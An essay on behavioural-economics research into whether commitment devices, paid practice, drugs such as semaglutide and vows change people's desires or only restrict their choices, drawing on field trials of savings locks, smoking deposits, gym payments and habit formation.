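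In July 2026 Joseph Schacht and colleagues reported on a trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 people seeking treatment. Patients on the drug had about 40% fewer heavy drinking days than the placebo group over the final four weeks and craved alcohol less in daily life, according to the medical information service epocrates. But the trial missed its main target because craving after exposure to alcohol cues in the laboratory was no lower, as AJMC (2026) reported. An earlier trial of a related drug, exenatide, enrolled 127 patients, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Brain scans of some of them showed a weaker response to alcohol cues, but heavy drinking did not fall overall. A fall in one measure of craving therefore does not show that a person wants alcohol less in general.

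Semaglutide might also work partly like a mild version of disulfiram, by causing nausea that makes drinking less appealing. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, 57% of patients on the drug had nausea, compared with 7% on placebo. They think nausea is unlikely to explain the reduction in drinking, because the reduction continued after most stomach symptoms had passed. But they didn't measure the symptoms systematically enough to compare them with drinking.

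The researchers also couldn't fully control what patients believed about their treatment. Patients wore blindfolds and listened to music during the injections so that they wouldn't notice the click of the semaglutide pen. But they could still weigh themselves, and those on semaglutide lost an average of 11.2 kg, compared with 2.2 kg on placebo. Five people left the placebo group after getting semaglutide prescribed elsewhere.

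We still have no results from a removal test. Klausen and colleagues collected no drinking data after week 26, and their follow-up call five weeks later was about safety. Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption* reports that the tablets' long-term effect is also unknown. A return to drinking after the last dose would show that the change needed upkeep, but it would not prove that the drug had merely restrained people. Stopping semaglutide removes whatever was weakening the desire, whereas cancelling a fine removes an obstacle to acting on it. Craving scores from before and after the last dose would help show whether desire had fallen while people were taking the drug.

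### Why the tests can mislead

A new behaviour can pass the removal test even if the person's desires haven't changed. Someone who hasn't bought wine for a year may not go down the wine aisle simply because it is no longer on her usual route round the shop. The same problem arises in trials that pay people to exercise or wash their hands, if the behaviour continues after the payments stop. One check is to disturb the routine. If the shop moves the wine next to the bread and she buys a bottle, her habit had been keeping her from acting on a desire she still had. Psychologists run a related check on rats trained to press a lever for food, by making the food repulsive. A well-trained rat may keep pressing for food it no longer wants.

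A person may also behave differently because she has learned something. In Chennai, men who had been on the sobriety incentive throughout were about 14 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose it over 150 rupees at the end, though the estimate is imprecise. They may have come to care more about being sober, or they may have learned that the incentive helped, which would make it worth more to them even if they wanted alcohol as much as ever. Researchers could check by giving the same information to people who hadn't been on the incentive. That won't always work, because a man who reads that he could get through a working day sober may not believe it until he has done it.

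A changed desire and a restricted choice are hardest to tell apart when the restriction itself changes the desire. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox is Elster's central example in *Sour Grapes* (1983), his book on adaptive preferences, which are desires that have shifted to fit what is available. The fox changes his belief about the grapes, but people can also stop wanting what they can't have without misjudging it. For example, a drinker on a ship with no alcohol may want it less each week.

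Elster distinguishes adaptation from deliberately shaping one's own desires, as Pascal's unbeliever tries to do. Adaptation is unintended, and typically works by making a person think less of what she can't have. Elster also distinguishes it from learning by whether the change reverses when the option becomes available. If someone lowered the branch, a fox who had tried the grapes and disliked them would still leave them alone, but one who had only adapted would presumably eat them.

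The craving test and the removal test can give different answers about the same person. While the drinker is at sea, she reports little craving and would pay nothing to keep a bottle locked away, because her desire really has weakened. Her desire returns once she is back in port, and the removal test suggests that only the lack of alcohol kept her sober. Each result is correct for the time of the test, so researchers need to measure craving before, during and after the restriction. Elster notes that people can also want a thing more because it is forbidden, so a high craving score under a ban may overstate how much they would want the thing if it were allowed.

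Together, the tests are better at detecting a restriction than at proving a change of desire. If a person moves her drinking to the evening, or asks for a pill that will make her ill if she drinks, that is good evidence that she still wants to drink. Showing that her desire has changed takes several results. She should keep behaving in the new way when she knows the constraint has gone, including in unfamiliar surroundings. She should also report little craving, look for no substitute and see no point in paying for a restriction. None of the drinking treatments has yet met all of these conditions. Semaglutide has come closest, on the evidence about craving and substitution, but no one has yet shown what happens after people stop taking it.

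Someone who met all these criteria might still have the same final goals, such as staying healthy. To find out whether a person values something for its own sake, you have to take away their other reasons for wanting it. If a runner quits as soon as a doctor tells her that running is bad for her, she was probably running for her health, however much she had come to look forward to it.

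## How well commitment devices have worked

Offering people a commitment device usually changes their average behavior. In field trials it has raised savings, helped some smokers quit and made workers more productive. But most people turn the offer down when their own money is at stake, and in several trials more than half of those who accepted broke the terms and paid the penalty.

Whether a trial looks like a success depends on whose results one counts. Researchers usually report the effect on everyone who got the offer, including those who refused it. The effect on those who accepted is harder to estimate. Comparing them with the refusers is unreliable, because people who sign up for a savings lock may already have been keener savers. But if the offer makes no difference to those who refuse it, the whole effect must come from those who accept. If such an offer raises average savings by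 10 pesos and a quarter of people accept, it must have raised the accepters' savings by an average of 40 pesos.

### A locked savings account

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2005) worked with a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them an account that stayed locked until the client reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account and differed only in the lock and an optional savings box, to which the bank kept the key. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened one of these accounts.

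A year later, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. That was about 80% of their initial savings, though the estimate is imprecise. The researchers estimated an effect of 1,715 pesos for those who opened an account.

Some of this might have come from the marketers' visit, since they also urged clients to save and had them write down a goal. Another group got the same visit without the offer, and its savings did not rise detectably. The average savings of clients offered the account did not rise significantly more than this group's either, because a few large balances made the averages noisy. The result is clearer for the share of clients who increased their savings. This share was about ten percentage points higher among clients offered the account than in the control group, and also significantly higher than among clients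 who only got a visit.

The lock prevented clients from withdrawing money but didn't require them to deposit more. Half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who had locked their money until they saved a chosen amount, only six reached it within the year.

The survey had also asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Women who were impatient only in the first choice were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account, which suggests some of them knew about their present bias. The difference among men was small and could have been due to chance.

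### Staking money on quitting smoking

In another Philippine trial, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account in which they deposited their own money for six months and lost it if they then failed a nicotine test. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, reports that 11% accepted and that the offer raised the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the people who signed, the contract raised their chance of quitting by about 27 points. Yet 66% of those who signed failed the test and forfeited an average of 277 pesos.

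Giné and his colleagues also gave the smokers a surprise nicotine test at twelve months and found that the contract's effect on smoking had lasted, even though the smokers no longer had money at stake. A nicotine test doesn't measure cravings, however, so the former smokers may still have craved cigarettes.

Smokers who put down a deposit lose it if they fail to quit, whereas most programmes offer a reward for quitting. Scott Halpern and colleagues compared the two in a 2015 trial with 2,538 people, all employees of the American company CVS Caremark or their friends and relatives. Some could earn about $800 by quitting. Others had to put down $150, which they would get back with another $650 if they quit. Of those assigned to the reward, 90% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those assigned to the deposit.

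After six months, 15.7% of everyone assigned to a reward had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of those assigned to a deposit and 6.0% of those given the usual help. Among people who would have accepted either scheme, however, the deposit raised the quit rate by an estimated 13.2 percentage points more than the reward did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 22.8). An employer choosing one scheme for everybody should therefore choose the reward, but a smoker willing to risk the $150 should probably choose the deposit.

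### Harsher pay terms and phone limits

Take-up was higher in a trial that followed workers at an Indian data-entry firm for a year (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, *Self-Control at Work*, 2013). According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, the 102 workers normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered accurately. A harsher contract paid half that rate if they missed a target and the normal rate, with no bonus, if they met it. A worker who cared only about pay and had no trouble working hard would never choose these terms. Yet workers chose them 36% of the time when they had the choice, and the terms raised output as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have.

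Kaur and colleagues also assigned paydays at random and found that people worked harder as payday approached. Present bias predicts this, because the reward for effort then comes sooner. The workers who showed this pattern most strongly also tended to gain most from the harsher terms, and this link grew stronger with experience. These workers chose repeatedly and could see the results in their pay, whereas the smokers chose once and had to wait six months. This may partly explain why the device suited its users better.

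Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested a commitment device with no money at stake in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users an app for setting daily limits on their use of other apps, with each new limit taking effect the next day. Most of those given the app set limits. Over twelve weeks, access to the app cut time on social media and other tempting apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. Accepting was easy because a person who set a limit too low lost only some browsing time and could loosen it for the following day.

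### Why so few people accept

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, list earlier studies of penalty contracts, in which between 11% and 73% of people accepted.

Most people who refuse a commitment device may not need one. Some may want to keep their options open. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports a voucher experiment in which 10% of participants would pay to settle a choice in advance and 14.4% would pay to be able to decide later. Others may need a device without realising it. Most trials can't tell these groups apart because they don't measure how people who refuse a device would have done with one.

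DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, solved this problem in a trial with about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. A client typically hands over gold and borrows 70% of its value for three months at 7% a month. She can repay at any time, but if she hasn't cleared the loan by the end, she loses the gold and anything she has paid. This happens with 44% of the lender's loans, although borrowers in the trial estimated, on average, a 92% chance of getting their gold back.

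One group of borrowers received the usual loan. A second had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a 2% fee on any instalment paid late, and a third could choose between the two contracts. Compulsory instalments reduced the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and the cost of borrowing by 19%. But only 11% of those with a choice picked the instalment contract.

Everyone in the compulsory group paid in instalments, while only the willing 11% did in the choice group. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from the other 89%, who would refuse instalments if given the choice. Instalments saved these people an average of 192 pesos, and there was no sign that they gained less than the people who chose instalments.

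DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that a borrower would need a discount rate of more than 1,000% for impatience alone to justify refusing instalments. Instalments still saved borrowers money even after accounting for travel costs and the sentimental value of the gold. The researchers suspect that borrowers refuse out of overconfidence, because someone who is sure she will repay sees no point in guarding against default. But neither overconfidence nor present bias, as measured in the study, predicted who chose instalments, so this explanation remains a guess.

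Making the restriction compulsory avoids the problem of low take-up. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online learning platform that learners could enter only with a current booking for a study session. The paper reports that this scheme worked, whereas an earlier one that only prompted students to schedule their study had failed, and it attributes the difference to enforcement. The comparison is loose because the two schemes ran in different settings and the researchers did not assign learners to the new one at random.

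The booking rule and the compulsory instalments were imposed on people, so neither counts as a commitment device. They show that a restriction can help people who would have refused it. This supports mandates more than self-binding, and it means low take-up of a commitment device is poor evidence that people would not benefit from it.

### Penalties that are too weak

John's own trial shows what can go wrong for those who do accept. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and gave each a personal plan to save for an upcoming expense, such as school fees, and a free savings account containing 100 pesos. She then offered a random half a contract that made the plan binding. Those who signed promised a fixed deposit every week or two and chose a penalty, payable to charity, for falling behind. John explains in a summary for the World Bank that the bank closed the account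 and charged the penalty once a client was three deposits behind. Another quarter of the sample could instead open a locked account like the one in the earlier trial, and the rest got no further offer.

People offered the instalment contract had saved 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, even after penalties, by the time their expenses fell due (about 130 days later on average). The locked account raised savings by only 148 pesos, although more people accepted it (42% against 27%). This fits the weakness of the earlier lock, because the instalment contract penalised people for failing to deposit, and depositing was the part they found hard.

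Of those who took the instalment contract, 55% defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos each, about a day's wage. The rest saved enough to raise the average across everyone offered the contract, including the 73% who refused it. A bank looking only at that average would consider the product a clear success.

A contract can go wrong this way for anyone who slightly misjudges her present bias. The person choosing between 6 now and 10 tomorrow, for example, set her fine for taking the 6 too low. She actually gives the future half weight, so only a fine above 1 will make her wait. The table shows what happens if she judges her bias correctly, underestimates it slightly or doesn't expect it at all.

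| Weight she expects to give the future | Penalty she thinks she needs | Penalty she signs for | Early reward against waiting, on the day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | More than 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 against 5 | Waits and gets the 10 |
| 0.55 | More than 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.2 against 5 | Takes the 6, pays 0.8 |
| 1 | None | None | 6 against 5 | Takes the 6 |

The person in the middle row gives in and ends up with 5.2. Without a contract, she would have had 6. The person who expects no bias does better than she does because he never signs a contract.

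She could have chosen a larger penalty to be safe, but she would also face that penalty when she had a good reason to break the contract. If there is a one-in-five chance that a family emergency will force her to take the early reward, she loses 0.16 on average with a penalty of 0.8 and 0.6 with a penalty of 3. Someone who thinks 0.8 is enough will see the larger penalty as a waste.

About 80% of John's clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Her survey measured how inconsistent people's choices were and how much temptation they reported, which together gave a rough indicator of sophistication. Among people whose choices were equally inconsistent, the more sophisticated were less likely to sign, but those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. This is what we would expect from the table if more sophisticated people doubted that a small penalty would hold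 them and were wary of a large one.

Bad luck would be a simpler explanation for the defaults, but it doesn't fit their timing well. Poor households lose jobs and face hospital bills, and paying 150 pesos to get out of a savings plan may then be sensible. These shocks should occur throughout the contract, though, and more than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened their accounts. Most clients either never made a second deposit or completed the whole plan. The early defaults also suggest that some people made a different mistake, signing up because a friendly marketer was standing at their door. John considers this possibility among others and thinks that weak penalties fit the data best.

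High failure rates are common elsewhere. John's review of earlier studies includes commercial weight-loss bets, which only 20% of people won, with an average stake of $143. In another study, only 34% of patients with high blood pressure who paid in advance for visits to a doctor attended even one. The Indian data-entry workers did much better, and John notes that they faced large penalties and set themselves cautious targets. With a device that removes an option altogether, the person doesn't have to guess how large a penalty she needs.

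A contract can also harm someone who keeps it. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) imagine a runner, Rachel, who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. To avoid paying, she runs the whole way. But she made the promise at home, where she may have forgotten how much the last few miles hurt. If the pain of running the whole way outweighs the benefit, the contract has made her worse off. Rachel would still count as a success in a trial that measured only whether people kept their contracts.

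### Hard and soft commitments

Bryan and colleagues call a commitment hard if breaking it has real economic consequences and soft if the consequences are mainly psychological. A savings account is a hard commitment if the saver forfeits interest after missing a deposit, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is a soft one. Many devices fall in between. Of the 202 clients who opened a locked account in Mindanao, 167 also paid a small fee for a savings box. The box was easy to break open, so it worked mostly as a reminder of their decision.

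A soft commitment avoids the losses that John's clients suffered, but it may be too weak to change anything. The evidence that it helps people lose weight is modest. In *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change*, Coupe, Peters and colleagues reviewed ten studies of written contracts and public pledges with no money attached. In three randomised trials with 409 participants, people in programmes that included a commitment lost 1.5 kg more than the control groups over the first six months. In two trials that lasted a year, the difference was 1.7 kg, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

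The difference in these figures could come from the advice on diet and exercise rather than from the commitments, because the control groups got little or no help of any kind. Only two studies compared the same programme with and without a commitment. In one, women who made their goal public had achieved more of it after six months (89% versus 81%). In the other, the contract made no significant difference.

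An appointment may be a more useful soft commitment, because it gives the person a time, a place and someone who expects them. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) offered men in Malawi either appointments for HIV tests or contracts with money at stake, and found the appointments more effective (*Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*). Appointments also help people who would otherwise have forgotten, so their success isn't purely a matter of self-control.

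### What accepting a device reveals

Economists have often treated take-up of commitment contracts as evidence of self-knowledge. Someone with no self-control problem gains nothing from a penalty on her own future conduct, so if she accepts one, she must expect to be tempted. Carrera and colleagues tested this inference in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. They offered contracts that penalised people for going too little, with no financial reward for going more. Many people accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But the researchers also offered contracts that penalised people for going too often, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

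About half of the people who had signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less. A person might want help going to the gym more, or conceivably less, but it is hard to see why she would want both. Ainslie's pigeons had passed a similar check, because they did not learn the response when it was needed to make the tempting reward available.

Ordinary misjudgement could produce this result. Suppose a contract would leave each of 100 people $2 worse off, but half of them overestimate its value by $3 and the other half underestimate it by $3. The 50 who overestimate it will sign. All 100 are then offered the opposite contract, which would also leave each of them $2 worse off. If their errors about the two contracts are unrelated, about 25 of the 50 who signed the first will also sign the second. That matches the proportion in the gym experiment, though nobody in the example has a self-control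 problem. Some people may also sign whatever they are offered because they like the idea of a contract or want to please the researcher.

Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between accepting a contract and either actual or perceived present bias. When they gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. One would expect it to rise if self-knowledge led people to sign. The fall makes sense for the person in the middle row of the table. Once she learns that her true weight is 0.5, she can see that a penalty of 0.8 is too small to keep her to her plan, so she should turn down the contract unless she can get a larger penalty.

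So signing up for a commitment device does not by itself show that a person understands her own weaknesses. She may have predicted her behavior accurately, been slightly too optimistic, or made no prediction at all. Refusing is also ambiguous, because she may need no help, know the device is too weak, or be as overconfident as the pawnshop borrowers. Willingness to pay for a restriction has the same problem, but it is better evidence of temptation if she would also refuse to pay for the opposite restriction.

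Defenders of commitment devices can accept most of this and still point out that some of the demand comes from people with self-control problems, as it did among the women in Mindanao and the data-entry workers in India. In Chennai, some rickshaw drivers gave up money for an incentive to stay sober, even after weeks of experience with it. Some people who would benefit also turn the devices down by mistake, so bad judgement is as much a reason to improve the offer as to withdraw it.

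Defenders of commitment devices can also argue that a device can help people even if they don't know themselves well. Of every 100 smokers who signed the Philippine contract, about 66 lost an average of 277 pesos, and perhaps 27 quit who otherwise would not have. Each extra person who quit therefore cost roughly 680 pesos in forfeited savings, or about $16 at the exchange rate in John's trial. Most smokers would consider that a good deal. John also acknowledges that people who fail may still benefit if they smoke less or save a little while trying.

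This is a strong defence of offering the smoking contract, but it depends on adding up gains and losses across different people. The smokers who lost their deposits did not get the health benefits, and if John's account also applies to them, many knew they had a problem but underestimated it. The defence is weaker for the gym contracts. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering these contracts left people worse off on balance, and that simply paying people for each visit could produce the same average increase in exercise more efficiently. But someone has to fund those payments, and a person trying to bind herself usually has only her own money to stake.

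## Whether rewarded practice leaves a lasting habit or desire

Paying people for each gym visit would cost much less if the payments could stop once the visits had become a habit. Aristotle and Pascal would expect this to work, since both thought people come to want what they practise. Several trials have in effect applied the removal test by paying people for a few weeks and then stopping.

The payments could also backfire, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who used to exercise for pleasure may start to think of it as paid work, and exercise less than before once the payments stop.

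### Paying students to exercise

*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports trials at two American universities. In Chicago, 40 students received only a leaflet about the benefits of exercise. Another 80 got the leaflet and $25 for going to the gym once within a week. The researchers then offered half of these 80 another $100 for going eight more times over the next four weeks.

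In the seven weeks after the payments ended, the students who had been offered the $100 went to the gym 1.24 times a week on average, up from 0.60 before the trial. Those paid for a single visit went from 0.70 to 0.76, and those who only got the leaflet went from 0.59 to 0.56. A first visit has its own difficulties, such as finding the changing room, but if these had been the only obstacle, one paid visit should have been enough to produce a similar increase.

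In San Diego, every student received $175, and the groups differed only in whether they had to visit the gym eight times, once or not at all. Average weekly visits rose from 0.52 to 1.46 over the following 13 weeks in the eight-visit group, and from 0.81 to 1.10 in the control group, which had no required visits. The extra visits can't have come from having more money. The eight-visit group also lost a little body fat while the control group gained some, which suggests that the eight-visit group was exercising more overall, not just moving its exercise to the gym. Attendance did not decline noticeably in either trial during the follow-up, which ended with the academic year.

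The whole gain came from students who had been going less than once a week. In San Diego, 26 of the 49 such students in the eight-visit group became regulars. The 11 in that group who were already regulars went slightly less often afterwards, while regulars in the other groups went slightly more. The reward may have crowded out their existing motivation, but 11 people are too few to tell.

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) repeated the Chicago trial at Berkeley with 111 students and staff who didn't exercise regularly, and tracked them beyond the winter break. During the paid month, people offered $100 for eight visits went 1.45 more times a week than the control group. Over the next eight weeks, the difference was 0.19 visits a week. After the break it was about 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

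Even the 0.19 is doubtful, because März (2019) showed in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* that Acland and Levy had misreported some of their estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed. So the closest repetition of the Chicago trial did not clearly reproduce its result.

### Do people see a habit coming?

Someone who plans to change herself through practice has to expect the practice to work. Acland and Levy measured this expectation by asking participants, before and after the paid month, how often they would go to the gym in later weeks. They also asked participants to choose between sums of money and coupons that paid a few dollars per visit. Someone who values a coupon paying $2 per visit at $6 presumably expects to go about three times.

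Before the paid month, participants predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they went on to make, and after it they still predicted two to four times as many. Over the month, the control group lowered its forecasts for weeks without a coupon by about 0.4 visits, while the paid group hardly changed its forecasts. Acland and Levy inferred that the paid group had discovered a habit it had not foreseen, which offset a general loss of optimism.

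If März is right, no habit formed, and people in the paid group were correct not to predict one. They may just have been slower to lose their optimism after a month of regular visits. The finding that people are generally overconfident doesn't depend on the disputed estimate, and such overconfidence would lead them to think they need no help building a habit.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found clearer signs of habit among smartphone users. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended, but they largely ignored this lasting effect when deciding how much to use their phones.

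### A contract after the payments

Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, combined payments with a commitment device in a trial of 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company with its own gym. For four weeks, some employees could earn $10 per gym visit for up to three visits a week. The researchers then invited about half of this group to stake their own money on not going more than 14 days without a visit over the next eight weeks. If they failed, the money went to charity. The other half got a nearly identical email that urged them to meet the same goal but didn't mention staking money.

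In a typical week before the trial, about 20% of employees used the gym. The payments raised this share by 18 percentage points in the group that later got only the encouraging email and by 20 points in the group that later got the contract offer. Royer and colleagues estimate that at least 70% of the increase was new exercise rather than exercise moved from elsewhere. From week 5 to week 13, the share was 3 points higher than in the control group with payments alone and 9 points higher with payments and the contract offer. For the rest of the year, payments alone made no detectable difference overall, but attendance in the contract group stayed about a quarter above the control group's. The American Economic Association's *When do financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (2016) reports that this gap was still noticeable after 12 and 18 months.

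Only 12% of those offered a contract signed one. If the offer affected only those who signed, the extra 6 points in the early weeks mean that the contract raised their chance of visiting in a given week by about 50 points. That is plausible, because someone who would otherwise never have gone could satisfy the contract by going every other week. Regular gym-goers were at least as likely to sign as people who rarely went, which fits Carrera and colleagues' doubts about what signing reveals.

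Royer and colleagues suggest that some people kept making their own commitments after the contract ended. Alternatively, a month may be too short to form an exercise habit, and the contract may have kept people exercising long enough to form one. If so, a temporary restriction can help produce a lasting change, as it would for the smoker who wants cigarettes out of reach for a year.

*The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a review of workplace schemes, provides some support for this second explanation. It describes a trial that paid $10 per gym visit for eight weeks. At follow-up, gym use was 9.3 percentage points higher than in the control group among people who had already been members, and 3.6 points higher among those who had not. In the trial by Royer and colleagues, four weeks of payments alone had no lasting effect on existing members. The longer period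 may explain the difference, although comparing separate trials is risky.

### Smaller rewards and a simpler habit

In 2021 Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues published a much larger gym trial, which they called a megastudy because it tested many programmes on the same population. According to Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*, it compared 54 four-week programmes among 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. CBS News describes a simple version that helped people plan their workouts, sent them text reminders and gave them points worth about 22 cents per visit. This version raised attendance by 9%.

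During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes had a detectable effect, raising weekly visits by between 9% and 27%. Ventura Breeze reports that the researchers followed attendance for another ten weeks and found a measurable effect for only 8% of the programmes, or about four of the 54. Even if no programme had a lasting effect, a test at the conventional 5% significance level would be expected to pick out two or three by chance.

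This result is discouraging for cheap reminders and rewards, but it is a weak test of whether practice has lasting effects. Even in the most effective programme, someone who normally went twice a week would have made only about two extra visits over the four weeks. In Chicago, by contrast, many students who almost never went to the gym had to go eight times in a month.

Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler activity, washing hands with soap. The sample was 2,900 rural households with young children in West Bengal, India (Hussam 2017, *Handwashing and Habit Formation*). Many received soap dispensers with sensors that recorded the time of each use. One group didn't know the researchers were tracking them, while another got feedback on how often they washed, and tickets for household goods if they washed at dinnertime (American Economic Association).

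Both monitoring and incentives increased handwashing, and the increases persisted well after both ended. Hussam and colleagues also told some households that monitoring would start at a later date. In the habit-stock model, this gives a person a reason to wash more straight away, because practice now will make washing easier once monitoring starts. These households did wash more before the monitoring began, much as smokers cut down when their state announced a future tax rise.

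The researchers conclude that people anticipate the habit and build it deliberately. The announcement might also have reminded families that handwashing matters, or made them wonder whether someone was already checking. Still, the result is a counterexample to the smartphone study, where people seemed to overlook the habit they were forming.

### How a habit differs from a desire

In the habit-stock model, a growing love of running counts as a habit. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly, to mean an act that a familiar cue triggers even when the person no longer values its result. For example, a man who has moved house may still drive to his old address after work, even though he doesn't want to go there.

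Psychologists distinguish habit from desire by making the reward worthless. Christopher Adams published a classic version of this test in 1982. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, giving some of them 100 rewarded presses and others 500. He then took the lever away and gave some rats in each group an injection that made them ill after they ate the pellets, which taught them to reject the pellets. He then returned all the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets.

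Among rats trained with 100 rewarded presses, those that had learned to reject the pellets pressed much less than those that still liked them, but among rats trained with 500, the two groups pressed about equally often. The longer training had made pressing independent of any desire for the food. Adams had to disconnect the lever for this test, because a rat that received a nasty pellet after each press could have learned to stop pressing.

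David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues found something similar in people in 2011. They gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. They ate less of it when they watched videos in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

Habits of this kind are harder to produce in the laboratory. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training failed to make people keep responding for a reward after it had lost its value. Repeating an act more often may not be enough to turn a human choice into a habit.

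A habit and a desire therefore fail under different conditions. If a gym closes, someone who went there out of habit may stop exercising, while someone who has come to love exercise will look for another gym. If exercise stops being enjoyable, the person who loved it has a reason to quit, but the person with the habit may keep going for a while.

### How long habits take to form

The best-known estimate of how long a habit takes to form comes from a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues. They asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day in response to a regular cue, such as finishing breakfast, and to rate how automatic it felt. The ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The median time to approach the plateau was 66 days, but individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The longest times are projections, because the study lasted only 84 days.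 Missing a single day made little difference.

A 2024 review by Ben Singh and colleagues covered 20 studies of health habits. The median time to form a habit was 59 to 66 days, the mean was 106 to 154 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. The means are much higher than the medians because some people take much longer than most. Most of these figures rely on people's own reports of how automatic an act feels, and none measures whether people would keep doing the act if its outcome lost its value to them.

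In a 2023 study, Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues measured how soon a person's behaviour became predictable from the circumstances, rather than relying on self-reports. They found that gym habits typically took months to form, whereas handwashing habits among hospital staff took weeks. This may help explain why handwashing persisted in West Bengal while most gym attendance did not. Acland and Levy suggest that some of their participants might have formed a habit if they had been paid for longer.

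### What is left when the payments stop

The table shows the gym results as differences from the comparison group. For the Chicago trial, it uses Acland and Levy's reanalysis, which compares students offered the $100 with those paid for a single visit. The percentages in brackets show how much of the original increase remained.

| Trial | During the payments | Roughly the next two months | Later |
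|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Gneezy, Chicago | 1.50 visits a week | 0.64 (43%) | Not tracked |
| Acland and Levy | 1.45 visits a week | 0.19 (13%), disputed by März | 0.10, not distinguishable from zero |
| Royer and colleagues, payments only | 18 percentage points | 3 points (17%) | No detectable difference overall |
| Royer and colleagues, payments and contract offer | 20 percentage points | 9 points (45%) | About a quarter above the control group |

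In the workplace trial, with payments alone, only a quarter of the increase in exercise remained in the first month after payments ended, and most of that was gone by the second. But these averages combine people who stopped with people who kept going. A month of paid practice seems to have a large lasting effect on a few people and none on most. Among employees who had not been gym members before, payments alone left attendance 3 to 4 points higher for the rest of the year. At Berkeley, changes in the paid group clustered around zero and around 1 to 1.5 extra visits a week.

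New information could explain some of the effect that remains after the rewards end. A student who has been to the gym eight times may have learned that she enjoys it more than she expected, or made friends there. Acland and Levy point out that such changes would probably last through a four-week holiday. If their participants did form something that faded over the winter break, habit explains it better than new information or friendship does.

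The most natural explanation for why the new gym members at the company kept going after the payments stopped is that exercising had become easier. They had already joined, completed the one-hour assessment and found a time to exercise. Their fees also came out of their pay automatically, so staying a member took no effort. Existing members had done all this before the trial, and they went back to their old attendance when the payments stopped.

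There is much less evidence that rewarded practice creates a new desire. At Berkeley, the only characteristic that predicted a large increase in attendance was agreeing beforehand that fitness is important, which suggests the payments helped people act on something they already valued. Likewise, parents in West Bengal presumably cared about their children's health before they had a soap dispenser. Researchers could test whether practice made people want exercise itself by checking whether those who later changed jobs or moved away joined another gym.

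## Vows, pledges and changes of identity

People in the gym trials agreed to exercise for a few weeks, whereas someone who takes a vow promises something for years or for life, and often hopes to become a different kind of person by keeping it. A vow can hold because she expects other people, or God, to punish her for breaking it, or because she dislikes going back on her word even when nobody would find out. These reasons leave her desire for what she gave up unchanged, but keeping the vow may also remove that desire.

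### A year before the vow

Chapter 58 of Benedict of Nursia's sixth-century Rule for monks makes it hard to join a monastery. According to a translation of the chapter, PALNI's *The Instruction for Receiving Brothers*, a newcomer must keep knocking for four or five days and put up with ill treatment. After a few days in the guest quarters he moves in with the novices, where a senior monk watches to see whether he truly seeks God. Two months later someone reads him the whole Rule and tells him that he is free to go if he can't keep it. He hears it again after another six months, and once more four months after that. After this third reading he may promise to stay in the monastery, follow its way of life and obey, and from that day he may not leave.

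The vow combines several kinds of pressure. The novice writes it out, lays it on the altar in front of the community and accepts that God will condemn him if he breaks it. He also gives away everything he owns. But the monks keep his old clothes in case he leaves, so Benedict evidently expected that some would. A monk who leaves gets his clothes back, but not his property or the written vow, which stays in the monastery.

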